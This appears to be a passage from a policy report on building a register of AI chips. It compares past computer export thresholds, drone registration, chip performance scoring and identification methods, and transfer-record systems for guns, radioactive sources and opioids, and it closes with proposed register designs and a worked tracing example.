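From 1996 on, the figures are for tier 3 countries. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2001 at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. An ordinary office machine therefore met or exceeded the level at which Congress had required a notice and a visit less than four years earlier.

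Computers at these speeds still had military uses. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, far slower than those desktops. The 1998 act required the President to report to Congress before raising the notice level. The report had to cover foreign supply, all potential military uses and the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known military uses. In practice, the administration had set the level according to what it expected to be on sale. Manufacturers forecast that an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001, and the administration set the new limit at 28,000.

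Such forecasts could also be wrong. The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS was based on the expected arrival of servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. GAO later surveyed ten companies and found that only Unisys had such a system, IT World Canada reported. An authority that raises a chip threshold on the advice of chip companies should expect similarly optimistic forecasts, because every increase exempts some of their products from the rules.

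A deeper problem was that the rules applied to single machines. By 2000 people had linked readily available computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, and no part of such a cluster needed a licence. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that the skills to build one existed worldwide, including in China and India, but that running one was harder than building it. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. It also called MTOPS outdated because it depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved between processors and memory.

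The replacements also had faults. Counting processors would have been simpler, but experts could not agree on what a processor was. A standard benchmark would have measured real work, but the result changed with the operating system, and designers could have tuned their machines to the test. In 2006 BIS settled on a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on long, 64-bit numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that the old formula had inflated the scores of chips that worked on short numbers. The change made sense at the time because weapons simulations need long numbers, but AI needs mostly short ones. An H100 performs around 30 times as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 64-bit numbers, and the 2006 measure would miss nearly all of that 8-bit performance.

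Part of the old system survives. *High performance computers*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires exporters of computers above the current limit to tier 3 countries to send BIS a report by the end of the following month. The report must include model and serial numbers, the end user's name and address, and the machine's speed. A transfer record for chips would contain nearly the same information, but this requirement covers only the first sale abroad.

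### Drones and the 250-gram line

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose a much simpler test when it ordered owners of small drones to register any that weighed more than 250 grams. An advisory task force had derived this threshold from the harm a falling drone could do. It assumed that a blow to the head with 80 joules of energy had a substantial chance of killing, and estimated that a 250-gram drone would fall at about 25 metres per second, which gives it a kinetic energy of 78 joules. The calculation is rough, but it ties the threshold to a danger, which the MTOPS limits had largely stopped doing. The test is also easy to apply, because owners only have to weigh the drone.

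Hobbyists paid $5 for one registration number, which they marked on every drone they owned. The FAA therefore had a list of these owners but no count of their drones. Commercial operators had to register each drone separately.

John Taylor, a model-aircraft hobbyist, challenged the FAA's registration rule in court. Congress had told the FAA in 2012 not to make any rule about model aircraft, and in Taylor v. Huerta (2017) the D.C. Circuit held that the registration rule was plainly such a rule. By then more than 800,000 people had registered, and the FAA had to offer refunds and delete records on request. Congress restored the requirement that December, and the following month the FAA announced that registrations had reached one million, covering 878,000 hobbyists and 122,000 commercial and other drones. The requirement was back after only seven months because Congress wanted the register.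 An agency that began registering chips under a doubtful reading of its powers could not count on Congress to step in.

A police officer cannot read the label on a drone flying overhead, so even a complete register would not help the officer identify who was flying it. The FAA therefore added a requirement called Remote ID, which has applied to operators since September 2023 and which the agency has enforced since March 2024. Most registered drones must now broadcast an identification number, their position and the position of the operator or take-off point. An officer can use the number to find the drone's entry in the register. Data-centre inspectors face a similar problem because the labels on the chips are inside closed servers that the owner will not want to switch off.

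Manufacturers adapted to the line as well. In 2019 the Chinese company DJI launched the Mavic Mini, which weighs 249 grams.

### Scoring a chip

For AI chips, US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), a customs broker's form for a US tariff on certain chips, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, the central operation in AI calculations. Datasheets usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The score is therefore usually the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. In an example from the notes to the tariff, reproduced by GOMSA (2026), a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations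 a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest counts.

Nvidia's datasheet for the server version of the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros. The rules exclude sparsity, so the rate that counts is 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a score of 15,832. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in the same year as the H100 at about $1,600, performs 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores 5,285.

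Both are above 4,800, the main threshold in entry 3A090 of the US control list. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists the entry's three TPP thresholds as 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. The two lower ones are combined with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
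| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density test stops designers from avoiding the main threshold by splitting a fast chip into several smaller ones. The entry also exempts chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, provided they score below 4,800. The RTX 4090 scores higher, so it is controlled even though most of its buyers wanted it for games.

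Designers calculate the scores for their own chips, so a dishonest designer could understate them. BIS now requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless a trusted designer attests otherwise. Since April 2026, new designers have had to apply for approval to make this attestation. A chip register could use the same presumption, so that the designer, which knows the most about the chip, would have to prove that it is too weak to count.

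### Chips just under the line, chips in bulk and old chips

The table gives approximate scores worked out from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Launched | Market | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | Data centres | 2,000 |
| A100 | 2020 | Data centres | 4,990 |
| H100 | 2022 | Data centres | 15,800 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | Gaming | 5,300 |
| RTX 4090 D | 2023 | Gaming, for China | 4,700 |
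| H20 | 2023 | Data centres, for China | 2,370 |
| B200 | 2024 | Data centres | 36,000 |

Nvidia made two of these chips because of the rules. The original controls of October 2022 covered a data-centre chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed but had a slower connection. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and rewrote the entry, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out. Nvidia then released the H20, 32 points under the 2,400 threshold, and the RTX 4090 D, about 100 points under the 4,800 threshold. Some computer exporters did the same in 1998, withdrawing licence applications and shipping machines of less than 2,000 MTOPS.

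The H20 was weak at arithmetic but had fast memory, which matters a lot for running AI models and which the TPP score does not count. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all. A power to add a model by name deals with such cases much faster than a new formula would, though companies will object that they cannot plan around it. Registration should give them less reason to design chips to stay under the threshold, because registering a chip does not prevent its sale. For the same reason, the threshold for registration can be well below the one for an export licence. A floor of 1,600 TPP for data-centre chips would include the H20 and even the V100.

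Large holdings of weaker chips are the modern form of the cluster problem. Three RTX 4090s have almost exactly the TPP of one H100, so 30,000 of them match 10,000 H100s in TPP. They would perform worse in practice, at least for training large models, because each has 24 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and lacks the H100's fast links between chips. But 67,000 H20s also match 10,000 H100s in TPP, and they do have such links. If a rule covered only chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the owner of those H20s would have nothing to register.

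Adding up scores closes this gap, and applicants for US export licences already have to do it. They must state the total TPP of the chips in each item they export, according to CustomsMobile, which reprints the regulations. A register could use a chip's speed to decide whether the maker enters it, and a holder's total score to decide whether the holder has to report. Someone with one gaming card would then have no duties, even if the card was fast enough to be registered. The law would have to treat companies under common control as one holder, or owners would divide their chips among companies to avoid reporting.

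The right limit depends on what the register is for. A limit of 12,000,000 TPP for a whole data centre equals about 760 H100s, which is small for an AI developer. But CNAS found that Chinese sellers of individual cards who stated their stock had an average of about 400 GPUs. A register meant to catch diversion would need a limit far below that, and resellers should probably report from the first chip.

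Over time, however, a fixed line would put more gamers on the register, just as the 2,000 MTOPS limit would have put office workers on it. The A100 was Nvidia's best chip in 2020, and the 2022 controls set their line at 4,800, just below the A100's score. A gaming card overtook the A100 two years after its launch. The RTX 5090, released in 2025, scores about 6,700, and if gaming cards continue to improve, mid-range ones will pass 4,800 too.

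Experts told GAO in 2000 that one way to avoid this was to tie the threshold to a published ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers. For chips, the law could set the threshold at a fraction of the score of the fastest chip on general sale and recalculate it every year. An automatic rule would at least spare officials an annual argument with manufacturers. But a regulator worried about a fixed danger should keep old chips on the list after the threshold rises above them. Ten thousand A100s still have the TPP of more than 3,000 H100s, and the arrival of better chips hasn't reduced what someone could do with them. Better software may even have increased it. A regulator that wants to preserve a lead over a rival country can let the old chips drop off the list.

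### Die, module or server

A law that defines which chips are covered must also specify the unit to be counted. The die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Once packaged, it goes on a module or card, and eight modules typically go into a server. A B200 contains two dies in one package, so a register of dies would count it twice. Nvidia has counted both ways. In 2025 it announced a rack with 72 Rubin packages as the NVL144, after its 144 dies, and later renamed it the NVL72.

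Servers are the easiest unit for an inspector to find, but their contents can change. In the 1990s a buyer could order a computer with one processor and three empty slots, and fill the slots later with processors that needed no licence. GAO recommended that the government consider rating each computer at the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to, but the agencies never examined the idea. With AI servers, the greater worry is that a smuggler could take out eight modules and leave the empty case, with its serial number, in the rack.

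Chips could be registered much as cars are, with a identification number for each one. US rules also require manufacturers to mark major parts, such as engines and doors, on car models that are often stolen, so that police can trace a car that has been taken apart. For chips, the sensible unit to register is the module or card, because it is the smallest thing people ordinarily buy, sell and replace. Each entry could also name the server that holds the module. When a technician swaps a faulty module, the owner would retire one entry and open another, without having to reregister the server.

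### From a printed number to a secret key

Vehicle identification numbers in the United States have had 17 characters since 1981. They encode the manufacturer, the type of car, the model year, the factory and a serial number. The ninth character is a check digit. To calculate it, a computer converts each of the other characters to a number, multiplies it by a weight for its position, adds up the results and divides by 11. The remainder is the check digit, with X standing for ten. If a clerk mistypes a character, the check digit almost always fails to match, and the computer can reject the entry. A check digit would cost little to add to a chip register, and it would be useful given that staff at New Zealand's gun register have had to correct or update about one entry in three.

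A check digit doesn't protect against deliberate copying. Criminals give stolen cars the numbers of similar cars that are legally on the road, and every copied number passes the check. The fraud is discovered only if somebody notices the same number in two places.

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires manufacturers to print a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date on every package of medicine, in a form that both people and scanners can read. Companies that sell the medicine on must pass this data to the buyer electronically with each sale. A wholesaler that receives a suspicious or returned package can ask the manufacturer whether it issued the serial number. Each company keeps its own part of a package's history, with no central register, and the Food and Drug Administration can request these records when it needs to trace a package.

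Printing the codes was quicker than connecting thousands of companies' computers, which took longer than planned. Congress gave the medicine trade ten years, until November 2023, to reach full electronic tracing. The agency then allowed another year, and after that it exempted manufacturers, wholesalers and large pharmacies until various dates in 2025 and small pharmacies until November 2026. The chip trade has far fewer companies, and a central register would need only one connection from each. In the medicine trade, a distributor can scan one code on a sealed case if the manufacturer has recorded which packages are inside. A rack of 72 chips could change hands with one scan in the same way.

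Nvidia's data-centre modules carry their serial numbers on a label and in memory that management software can read, so an owner can list thousands of chips without opening a server. But labels come off, and software can be altered to report a different number. A manufacturer can make the number more durable by burning it into fuses in the silicon, which nobody can reset. Researchers have also proposed identifying chips by minute differences that arise in manufacturing, known as physical unclonable functions, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that this needs more research.

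A number fused into a chip is hard to change, but anyone who has seen it can repeat it and claim to have the chip. A secret key solves this problem as follows.

1. At the factory, the chip receives a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside the chip and the maker enters the public key in the register.
2. To check the chip, an official's computer sends it a random number that it has never used before.
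3. The chip uses its private key to sign the number and returns the signature.
4. The official's computer tests the signature against the public key in the register. Only the private key could have produced a match.

Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier answer is useless, and an owner who has sold a chip can pass the test for it only if the buyer helps. The possibility of such help is the method's main limit. A correct answer proves that the chip exists and is connected to whoever replied, but the chip may be in another country and answering over the internet. To learn where it is, an official would need a separate check, such as timing how long the signal takes.

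The H100 already has much of what this requires. Ansari describes keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only software with a valid signature, and a function that lets others verify the chip's state. Nvidia built these for cloud customers who want to keep their data private, but a determined state with the chip in its laboratory would be harder to defend against than a cloud company. Ansari expects that a register of chips could be ready in the near term without fundamental research, and argues that the hardware should aim to make tampering evident, since no chip can resist all of it. A government that relied on the keys would also have to trust the companies that install them, because a factory that kept copies could imitate any chip it had made.

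Many chips in use cannot prove their identity with a cryptographic key. Nvidia introduced this function with the H100, so inspectors can identify the A100s and V100s still running in data centres only by their serial numbers. Other designers would have to provide a compatible function, and Huawei would have little reason to do so for a register run by the United States. The register should therefore accept a serial number for every module and a public key wherever there is one, and record which kind of proof each entry relies on. Inspectors could then check most of the newer chips remotely and inspect the rest in person.

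## Recording each change of owner

An inspector can use a serial number or a key to identify the chip in a rack, but needs a record of each sale to know who is supposed to have it. A government can let sellers keep their own records and ask for them when something goes wrong, or it can make companies report each transfer to one register. The United States does both. Gun dealers keep their own sales records, while holders of dangerous radioactive sources and distributors of opioid painkillers report transfers to a federal agency.

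| | Guns | Radioactive sources | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of an entry | Make, model, serial number, date, supplier or buyer | Make, model, serial number, strength, dates, both parties | Drug code, quantity, date, both parties |
| Who files it | The dealer, in its own book | Sender and recipient, to the regulator | Manufacturers and distributors, to the regulator |
| Deadline | Purchase form before the sale, book entry within seven days | End of the next business day | Middle of the month after each quarter or month |
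| Retention | Until the dealer closes, then indefinitely in a federal archive | In the holder's files, three years after it passes the source on | Two years in companies' files, much longer at the regulator |

### Guns: the dealer keeps the book

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires manufacturers and importers to mark every gun, and licensed dealers to record every gun they receive or transfer. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) administers the Act. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023), when a gun arrives, the dealer enters its manufacturer, model, serial number, type and calibre, the date and the supplier. When the gun leaves, the dealer adds the date and the buyer's name and address, or the licence number if the buyer is another dealer.

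A private buyer must also fill in Form 4473 with the dealer before the sale. WUTC (2013), a public radio station, described the form as three pages long. It includes the buyer's name and the gun's type, model and serial number, according to GAO's *ATF Compliance with Firearms Licensee Data Restrictions*. The dealer keeps both the form and the book. ATF usually learns who bought a gun only by tracing it.

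1. The police send ATF's tracing centre the make, model, calibre and serial number of a gun they have recovered.
2. Staff check the description, which is wrong at first for about 30 percent of guns, and look for the gun in ATF's own files, such as theft reports and earlier traces.
3. If they find nothing, they ask the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler bought the gun.
4. They ask the wholesaler which shop bought it.
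5. They ask the shop for the form with the buyer's name.

Each company has 24 hours to answer a trace request. If a dealer fails to do so, ATF can order it to hand over three years of records and then send new ones every month, but ATF has not had to issue such an order since 2002. In an emergency, the whole trace can take hours. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, a trace of the gun he left behind gave police his name, according to ATF (2026). Routine traces took two weeks that summer, according to an NBC News report cited in a law student's working paper, *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete* (Schlangen, 2026).

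About three-quarters of the 615,000 gun traces in fiscal 2024 led to a buyer, normally the first person to buy the gun from a shop. If that person sold it privately, the police have to find them and ask what happened to the gun, because the federal records contain nothing further unless it later passed through another dealer.

### A billion images that nobody may search by name

Congress chose this arrangement deliberately. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2022) lists four legal provisions against a national register of most modern guns. Machine guns and a few other weapons do have a federal register. The best-known provision, from 1986, forbids new rules that would send dealers' records to a government facility or establish "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions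 or dispositions", as Republican senator Grassley quoted it in a letter to GAO.

But a dealer who closes without a successor must send its records to ATF within 30 days. Over half the traces between 2000 and 2021 relied on such records. In November 2021 ATF had 920,664,765 of them, including an estimate for paper it had not yet scanned, according to Reason (2026). By June 2025 it had about 1.3 billion images and was receiving about 6.8 million more records a month, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). The two totals may not cover quite the same thing.

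ATF's staff may not search these images by a person's name, and the archive has no text recognition. A former director, Steven Dettelbach, said in 2024 that ATF pays to have the search function removed from its copy of Adobe Acrobat. The federal government therefore has a huge archive of gun sales but cannot lawfully use it to list one person's guns. In 2016 GAO examined four ATF data systems and found that two had not always complied with the ban on centralising dealers' records, though ATF fixed the problems during the audit.

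Schlangen argues that agencies could use AI to get around the ban without building a register. A model that had processed the images and other federal files could estimate which guns a named person owns. Schlangen does not claim that any agency does this today, and the estimates might be poor because many guns change hands privately. Still, scattering records protects owners' privacy less well if AI can combine them. A chip law that leaves records with sellers to protect privacy therefore also has to limit who may combine them.

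ATF gets some information in advance without receiving a record of every sale. If someone buys two or more handguns from the same dealer within five business days, the dealer must report the buyer. In 2021 dealers sent 669,000 such reports, covering 1.5 million handguns, and ATF used this data to complete 7 percent of that year's traces. ATF deletes the buyers' names after two years unless a trace has linked them to an investigation. Dealers must also report the used guns they take in, though not who buys them, if 25 or more guns are traced to them in a year within three years of being sold.

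Both ideas would suit chips. A law could require sellers to report every bulk order and keep the records of small sales in their own files. It could also require complete records from any reseller whose chips keep turning up in the wrong country. Another useful model is NTC Connect, a voluntary programme that lets ATF search the electronic sales records of large gun companies. ATF can search only by serial number, and the data stay with the company. A chip agency with such access to the files of Nvidia, the server makers and the distributors could trace a chip in minutes, if every company in the chain took part.

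How long gun dealers should keep records is still in dispute. From 1985 until 2022, dealers could discard records after 20 years. ATF then began to require them to keep all records until they closed. In May 2026 it proposed to return to a limit of 20 years, or perhaps 30, and for the first time to destroy the closed dealers' records in its archive when they reach the same age. It noted that 89 percent of successful traces in 2024 needed only records less than 20 years old. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, written for the gun-control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) replied that the other 11 percent is still a large number of traces. In 2025 more than 50,000 traces relied on closed dealers' records over 20 years old. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject in November, according to Targeted News Service.

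Chips become obsolete much faster than guns, so no one needs to keep chip records for 30 years. It would make more sense to keep each record until the owner reports scrapping the chip, and for a few years afterward in case an investigator discovers that the report was false.

### Radioactive sources: both sides report

Since 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its National Source Tracking System to follow the most dangerous sealed radioactive sources, such as the cobalt in some cancer-treatment machines. Anyone who makes, ships, receives, dismantles or disposes of such a source must report doing so by the end of the next business day. The sender gives the source's make, model, serial number and strength, the recipient's name and licence number, and the dates of shipping and expected arrival. The recipient files a separate report when the source arrives. If a source goes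 missing on the way, an official can see within days that the recipient's report hasn't come in.

Every January, each holder must compare the sources it has with its entries in the system and resolve any differences by the end of the month. It must correct any error within five business days of discovering it. A chip owner could make the same comparison by computer, and far more often, but someone else would still have to check that the chips were really there.

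GAO's covert tests found a weakness that accurate reporting could not have fixed. In 2007 its investigators invented a company with no real premises, got a licence from the NRC in 28 days and altered the licence to remove the limit on how much they could buy. Two suppliers then agreed to sell them dozens of industrial gauges containing radioactive material. The investigators also applied to Maryland, which runs its own licensing, but withdrew when officials said they would visit the site.

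In 2016 GAO reported a second test, in which three fictitious companies applied for licences. Only one received a licence, and suppliers agreed to sell it enough material, across two orders, to reach the tracking system's threshold. For a 2022 report, investigators forged licences instead of applying for them. Two suppliers accepted the forgeries and shipped material, which the investigators refused on delivery.

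None of these orders would have appeared in the tracking system, because it covers only the two most dangerous of five categories of source and each order was in the third category or below. The NRC had considered adding the third category in 2009, but its commissioners split evenly and the change failed. A buyer could still collect a dangerous quantity without buying a single tracked source. Similarly, if the law required reports only for large sales of chips, someone could collect a large number unnoticed by buying small lots from many sellers. Small transfers between businesses therefore need at least a brief entry, so that an official can add them up.

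The forgeries worked because the suppliers relied on paper copies of licences. For the two highest categories, a seller must check the buyer's licence with the regulator or in the regulator's database, but for the third it could accept a copy. In a chip register, the seller should look up the buyer's account before shipping. Requiring this for every sale, large or small, would cost almost nothing. It would not stop a fraudster who had opened an account with false papers, so someone should also visit new companies that want to buy many chips.

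### Opioids: the data showed the surge

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, everyone who handles a controlled drug between the factory and the patient must register with what is now the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Registered companies may sell only to one another until a pharmacy or doctor supplies the patient. The DEA calls this a closed system. Manufacturers and distributors report their opioid sales to a DEA database called ARCOS (Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System). An entry includes the drug's code, the quantity, the date and the registration numbers of seller and buyer. Bottles have no individual numbers in ARCOS, so the DEA can follow quantities but not a particular bottle.

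An official could therefore use ARCOS to see how much a pharmacy was buying, which ATF cannot do for a gun owner. Yet the opioid trade grew for years while the DEA was collecting this data. In 2019 The Washington Post and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper won the release of the data in court. Companies had distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 through 2012, and the yearly number had risen from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion. A single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years.

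Delay was part of the problem, since the DEA might not learn of a January sale until mid-April, but Kermit's pharmacy kept buying for far longer than that. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the epidemic and had made too little use of its data and its strongest powers. The DEA also raised its yearly limit on how much oxycodone companies could make by about 400 percent between 2002 and 2013, a decision that more complete sales records would not have changed.

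Drug distributors were supposed to report suspicious orders, but often failed to. Even a conscientious distributor could see only its own sales, so it could not tell when a pharmacy was also buying from several others. In 2018 the DEA began to show distributors how many competitors had recently supplied a customer, and Congress required this kind of sharing later that year. Chip distributors could use similar information. An order for 500 chips from a small cloud company might look reasonable until the distributor learns that six others have filled similar orders from the same company that month.

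A chip register needs automatic warnings and someone whose job is to act on what it records. For example, the register could flag a company that owns far more chips than its data centres have the electricity to run. Inspectors could also check the register by counting the chips, which last for years. The DEA could not do this with pills that patients had already swallowed.

### What chip exporters already record

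US export rules already require some of these records. Before shipping a controlled chip from the United States, an exporter files an electronic declaration listing the consignee, destination, quantity, value, export classification and any licence number. The exporter must keep the contracts, invoices and correspondence for five years. Foreign companies that re-export controlled chips must also keep records.

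Licences can add further conditions. In 2026 BIS set terms for exporting Nvidia's H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100, to China. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, exporters and recipients must submit plans for physical security and for know-your-customer checks, in which a seller finds out who its customers are and who controls them. They must also list remote users in countries of concern. IAPS thinks BIS has almost no leverage to enforce these conditions after the chips reach China.

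These records have large gaps. The ordinary declaration doesn't list each chip's serial number, so an official who finds a smuggled H100 cannot match it to a shipment without the companies' own files. No US declaration is needed for sales inside the United States or for the many AI servers that travel from factories in Taiwan to customers elsewhere in Asia. The five-year rule for keeping records is also short for hardware still in use after eight or nine years. An exporter that shipped a V100 in 2017 could have thrown away the paperwork in 2022.

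### Designs for a chip register

In February 2024, CNAS (2024) urged BIS to create a chip registry and inspect chips at random. Two months later, Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* proposed a more detailed version, in which makers of high-end chips would register each chip with BIS and companies would then report every transfer.

Convergence Analysis, an AI-governance research group, expected the first step to be easy. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for chips that companies sold rather than kept, so BIS would need only two or three firms to cooperate. Google now sells TPUs to others too, but the number of firms is still small. Reporting every transfer would be harder. US law already makes American companies report some transfers of weapons and military technology, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies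 report a sale between them. The United States could extend its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and cut off companies that refused to report. Convergence Analysis warned that allies would probably object to this as surveillance. It also noted that a president could order BIS to set up the register but would need Congress to provide the money to run it.

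Another proposal would put an international non-profit body in charge. Its name would be OHGOOD, for Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. It comes closest to a working procedure:

1. The maker sends the body each new chip's identifier and specifications.
2. A company that wants to buy chips opens an account and proves its identity, including who ultimately controls it.
3. Buyer and seller report each sale within about seven days, and the register changes the owner once both have confirmed.
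4. Owners report chips that they have lost, scrapped or had stolen. A large loss may lead to an investigation.
5. The body stops tracking chips that go to low-risk owners, such as a gamer with one card, and chips that have become too old to matter.

Requiring both parties to confirm a sale is the most valuable of these rules. Without it, a smuggler could report a sale to an innocent company and stop being responsible for the chips. If the buyer must confirm, a false sale stays pending and the seller remains the owner on record. A shell company the smuggler controls would confirm the false sale, so the identity check has to come first.

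When a chip is sold to a low-risk owner and removed from the register, the retailer would keep a record, such as an order number, so that investigators could trace the sale. A high-risk buyer that later bought the chip second-hand would have to register it again. The proposal suggests auditing retailers that remove large numbers of chips this way, since a corrupt retailer could report sales to thousands of gamers who don't exist.

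The refundable deposit is more doubtful. The maker would pay perhaps 5 percent of a chip's price when it produced the chip, and whoever owned the chip would get the money back in five yearly instalments. At the H100's release price, the deposit would be about $1,700 and each instalment $340. Owners would have a reason to keep their entries up to date, and an unclaimed instalment would alert the body that something had happened to the chip. An owner would also lose part of the deposit if a random check found its entry wrong. This should work well against carelessness. But a smuggler who can charge 10 percent extra for a forbidden chip would willingly lose 5 percent, and one who wanted to avoid attention could keep claiming the instalments through the company still on record. The body would need penalties that grow with the value of the missing chips.

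In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies start with a shared register. At a minimum, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would report to it. Later, the allies would add random audits from the factory to the data centre and a chain of custody, under which the last company on record is responsible if a chip disappears. Eventually, they would sell advanced chips only to states that accepted international rules on AI development.

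Reports from those six companies would cover most of the largest owners but do little against smuggling. The six don't include the server maker Supermicro or the cloud company Megaspeed, which figure in the two largest cases of alleged diversion. Belfield wrote that most assessments considered diversion relatively small, but given the estimates of 2025 and 2026, distributors, server makers and smaller cloud companies also need to report from the start.

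*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register so that governments could halt the training of dangerously powerful models. It combines the register with chain-of-custody records, know-your-customer checks and checks of where chips are after a sale. It also argues that the register would fail without limits in the hardware and legal controls on production and sales. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains why such a system should track chips instead of looking for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and several small ones can increasingly work together on one training run, but the chips come from a few factories that inspectors can watch.

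Scher and Thiergart assume that the party trying to cheat is a powerful state. Confirmation from the buyer and seller is therefore weak evidence, since the state could order both to lie. They would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then track them with cameras or location checks. Inspectors could use the transfer record as a list of claims to check.

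### Who should keep the register

Nvidia could start a register soonest. It has the serial numbers of its own chips and a business relationship with most large buyers, and it could refuse repairs or software support for chips whose owners had not registered. But it earns money from sales that a strict register would expose, and AMD and Google would be unlikely to trust it with their customer lists. An industry association would ease its rivals' worry, but the conflict of interest would remain. Without a legal mandate, neither Nvidia nor an association could punish a reseller that needed no further help from the chipmakers.

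A national agency can compel reports and prosecute anyone who files a false one. BIS could also compare transfers with its licensing files and with intelligence that no company sees. However, Convergence Analysis called BIS severely underfunded, and the DEA's experience suggests that following up reports costs much more than collecting them. Abroad, BIS would also depend on other governments' cooperation or on the threat of cutting off supplies.

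Only an international body has much chance of covering chips on both sides of a treaty, including Huawei's. It would need each state's consent to enter a data centre, and negotiating that consent could take years. One compromise is the system used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which states keep detailed accounts of their own nuclear material and report to the agency, which checks them. Chip registers could work the same way if governments agreed early on a common format for identifiers and transfers. BIS or a similar national agency is the best choice for catching smugglers for now, since the task is urgent and the agency already has the legal powers.

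### Following 8,000 chips

Suppose a maker sells 8,000 chips to a server builder, which puts them into 1,000 servers. The builder sells the servers to a distributor, which sells them to a cloud company in another country. A few months later, the cloud company resells 25 servers, containing 200 of the chips, to a local trader. The table compares the entries under gun-style records and under a register to which both buyer and seller report.

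| Event | Sellers' own records | Central register |
|---|---|---|
| Maker finishes the chips | Maker lists 8,000 serial numbers in its files | Maker opens 8,000 entries |
| Sale to server builder | Maker records the buyer, builder records the supplier | Both confirm, and 8,000 entries move to the builder |
| Sale to distributor | Builder records the buyer and which chips are in which server | Both confirm, 8,000 entries move, and the builder adds server numbers |
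| Sale to cloud company | Distributor keeps a purchase form with the buyer's name and address | Both confirm, 8,000 entries move, and the cloud company adds the data centre's address |
| Resale of 200 chips | No entry, unless the law treats the cloud company as a dealer | Both confirm, 200 entries move to the trader, and 7,800 stay |

The register has to process 24,200 changes of owner, but the companies send only four transfer reports, each with a list of serial numbers, and eight confirmations. This is little work for firms that already manage their stock by computer. At the H100's release price, the OHGOOD deposit on the whole batch would be $13.6 million.

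Suppose customs officers at a port find one of the 200 chips and want to know where it should be. With sellers' records, they have to ask the maker, the builder and the distributor in turn. If each takes the full 24 hours, the officers get the cloud company's name in three days, provided foreign companies in the chain answer at all. They then have to ask the cloud company what happened to the chip. With the register, they can find the trader's name and address in one search.

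If the cloud company never reported the resale, the register still lists it as the owner. The officers learn only what the sellers' records would have shown them, though they learn it immediately. Even when an owner reports honestly, the address in the register can be wrong, because the owner may move servers between its buildings without selling any. To keep addresses correct, the law would have to require owners to report each move as well as each sale.

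The designs differ more when an official wants to know how many chips the cloud company owns. With only sellers' records, the official would have to ask every firm in the world that might have supplied the company and add up the answers. The distributor would report 8,000, and only the cloud company and the trader would know that 200 had been resold. With the register, the official can look up the company's account, which shows 7,800 chips if the company reported the resale. If the company hid it, the account still shows 8,000, but an inspector who visits the data centre will find 25 servers missing.

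With a seven-day limit, a dishonest trader could move the servers across two borders before the cloud company's report was due. For a large batch, it would be better to require the report by the next business day, as for radioactive sources, or to require the parties to confirm the sale before the servers leave the building.

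## Bringing in existing owners, and how registers grow or end

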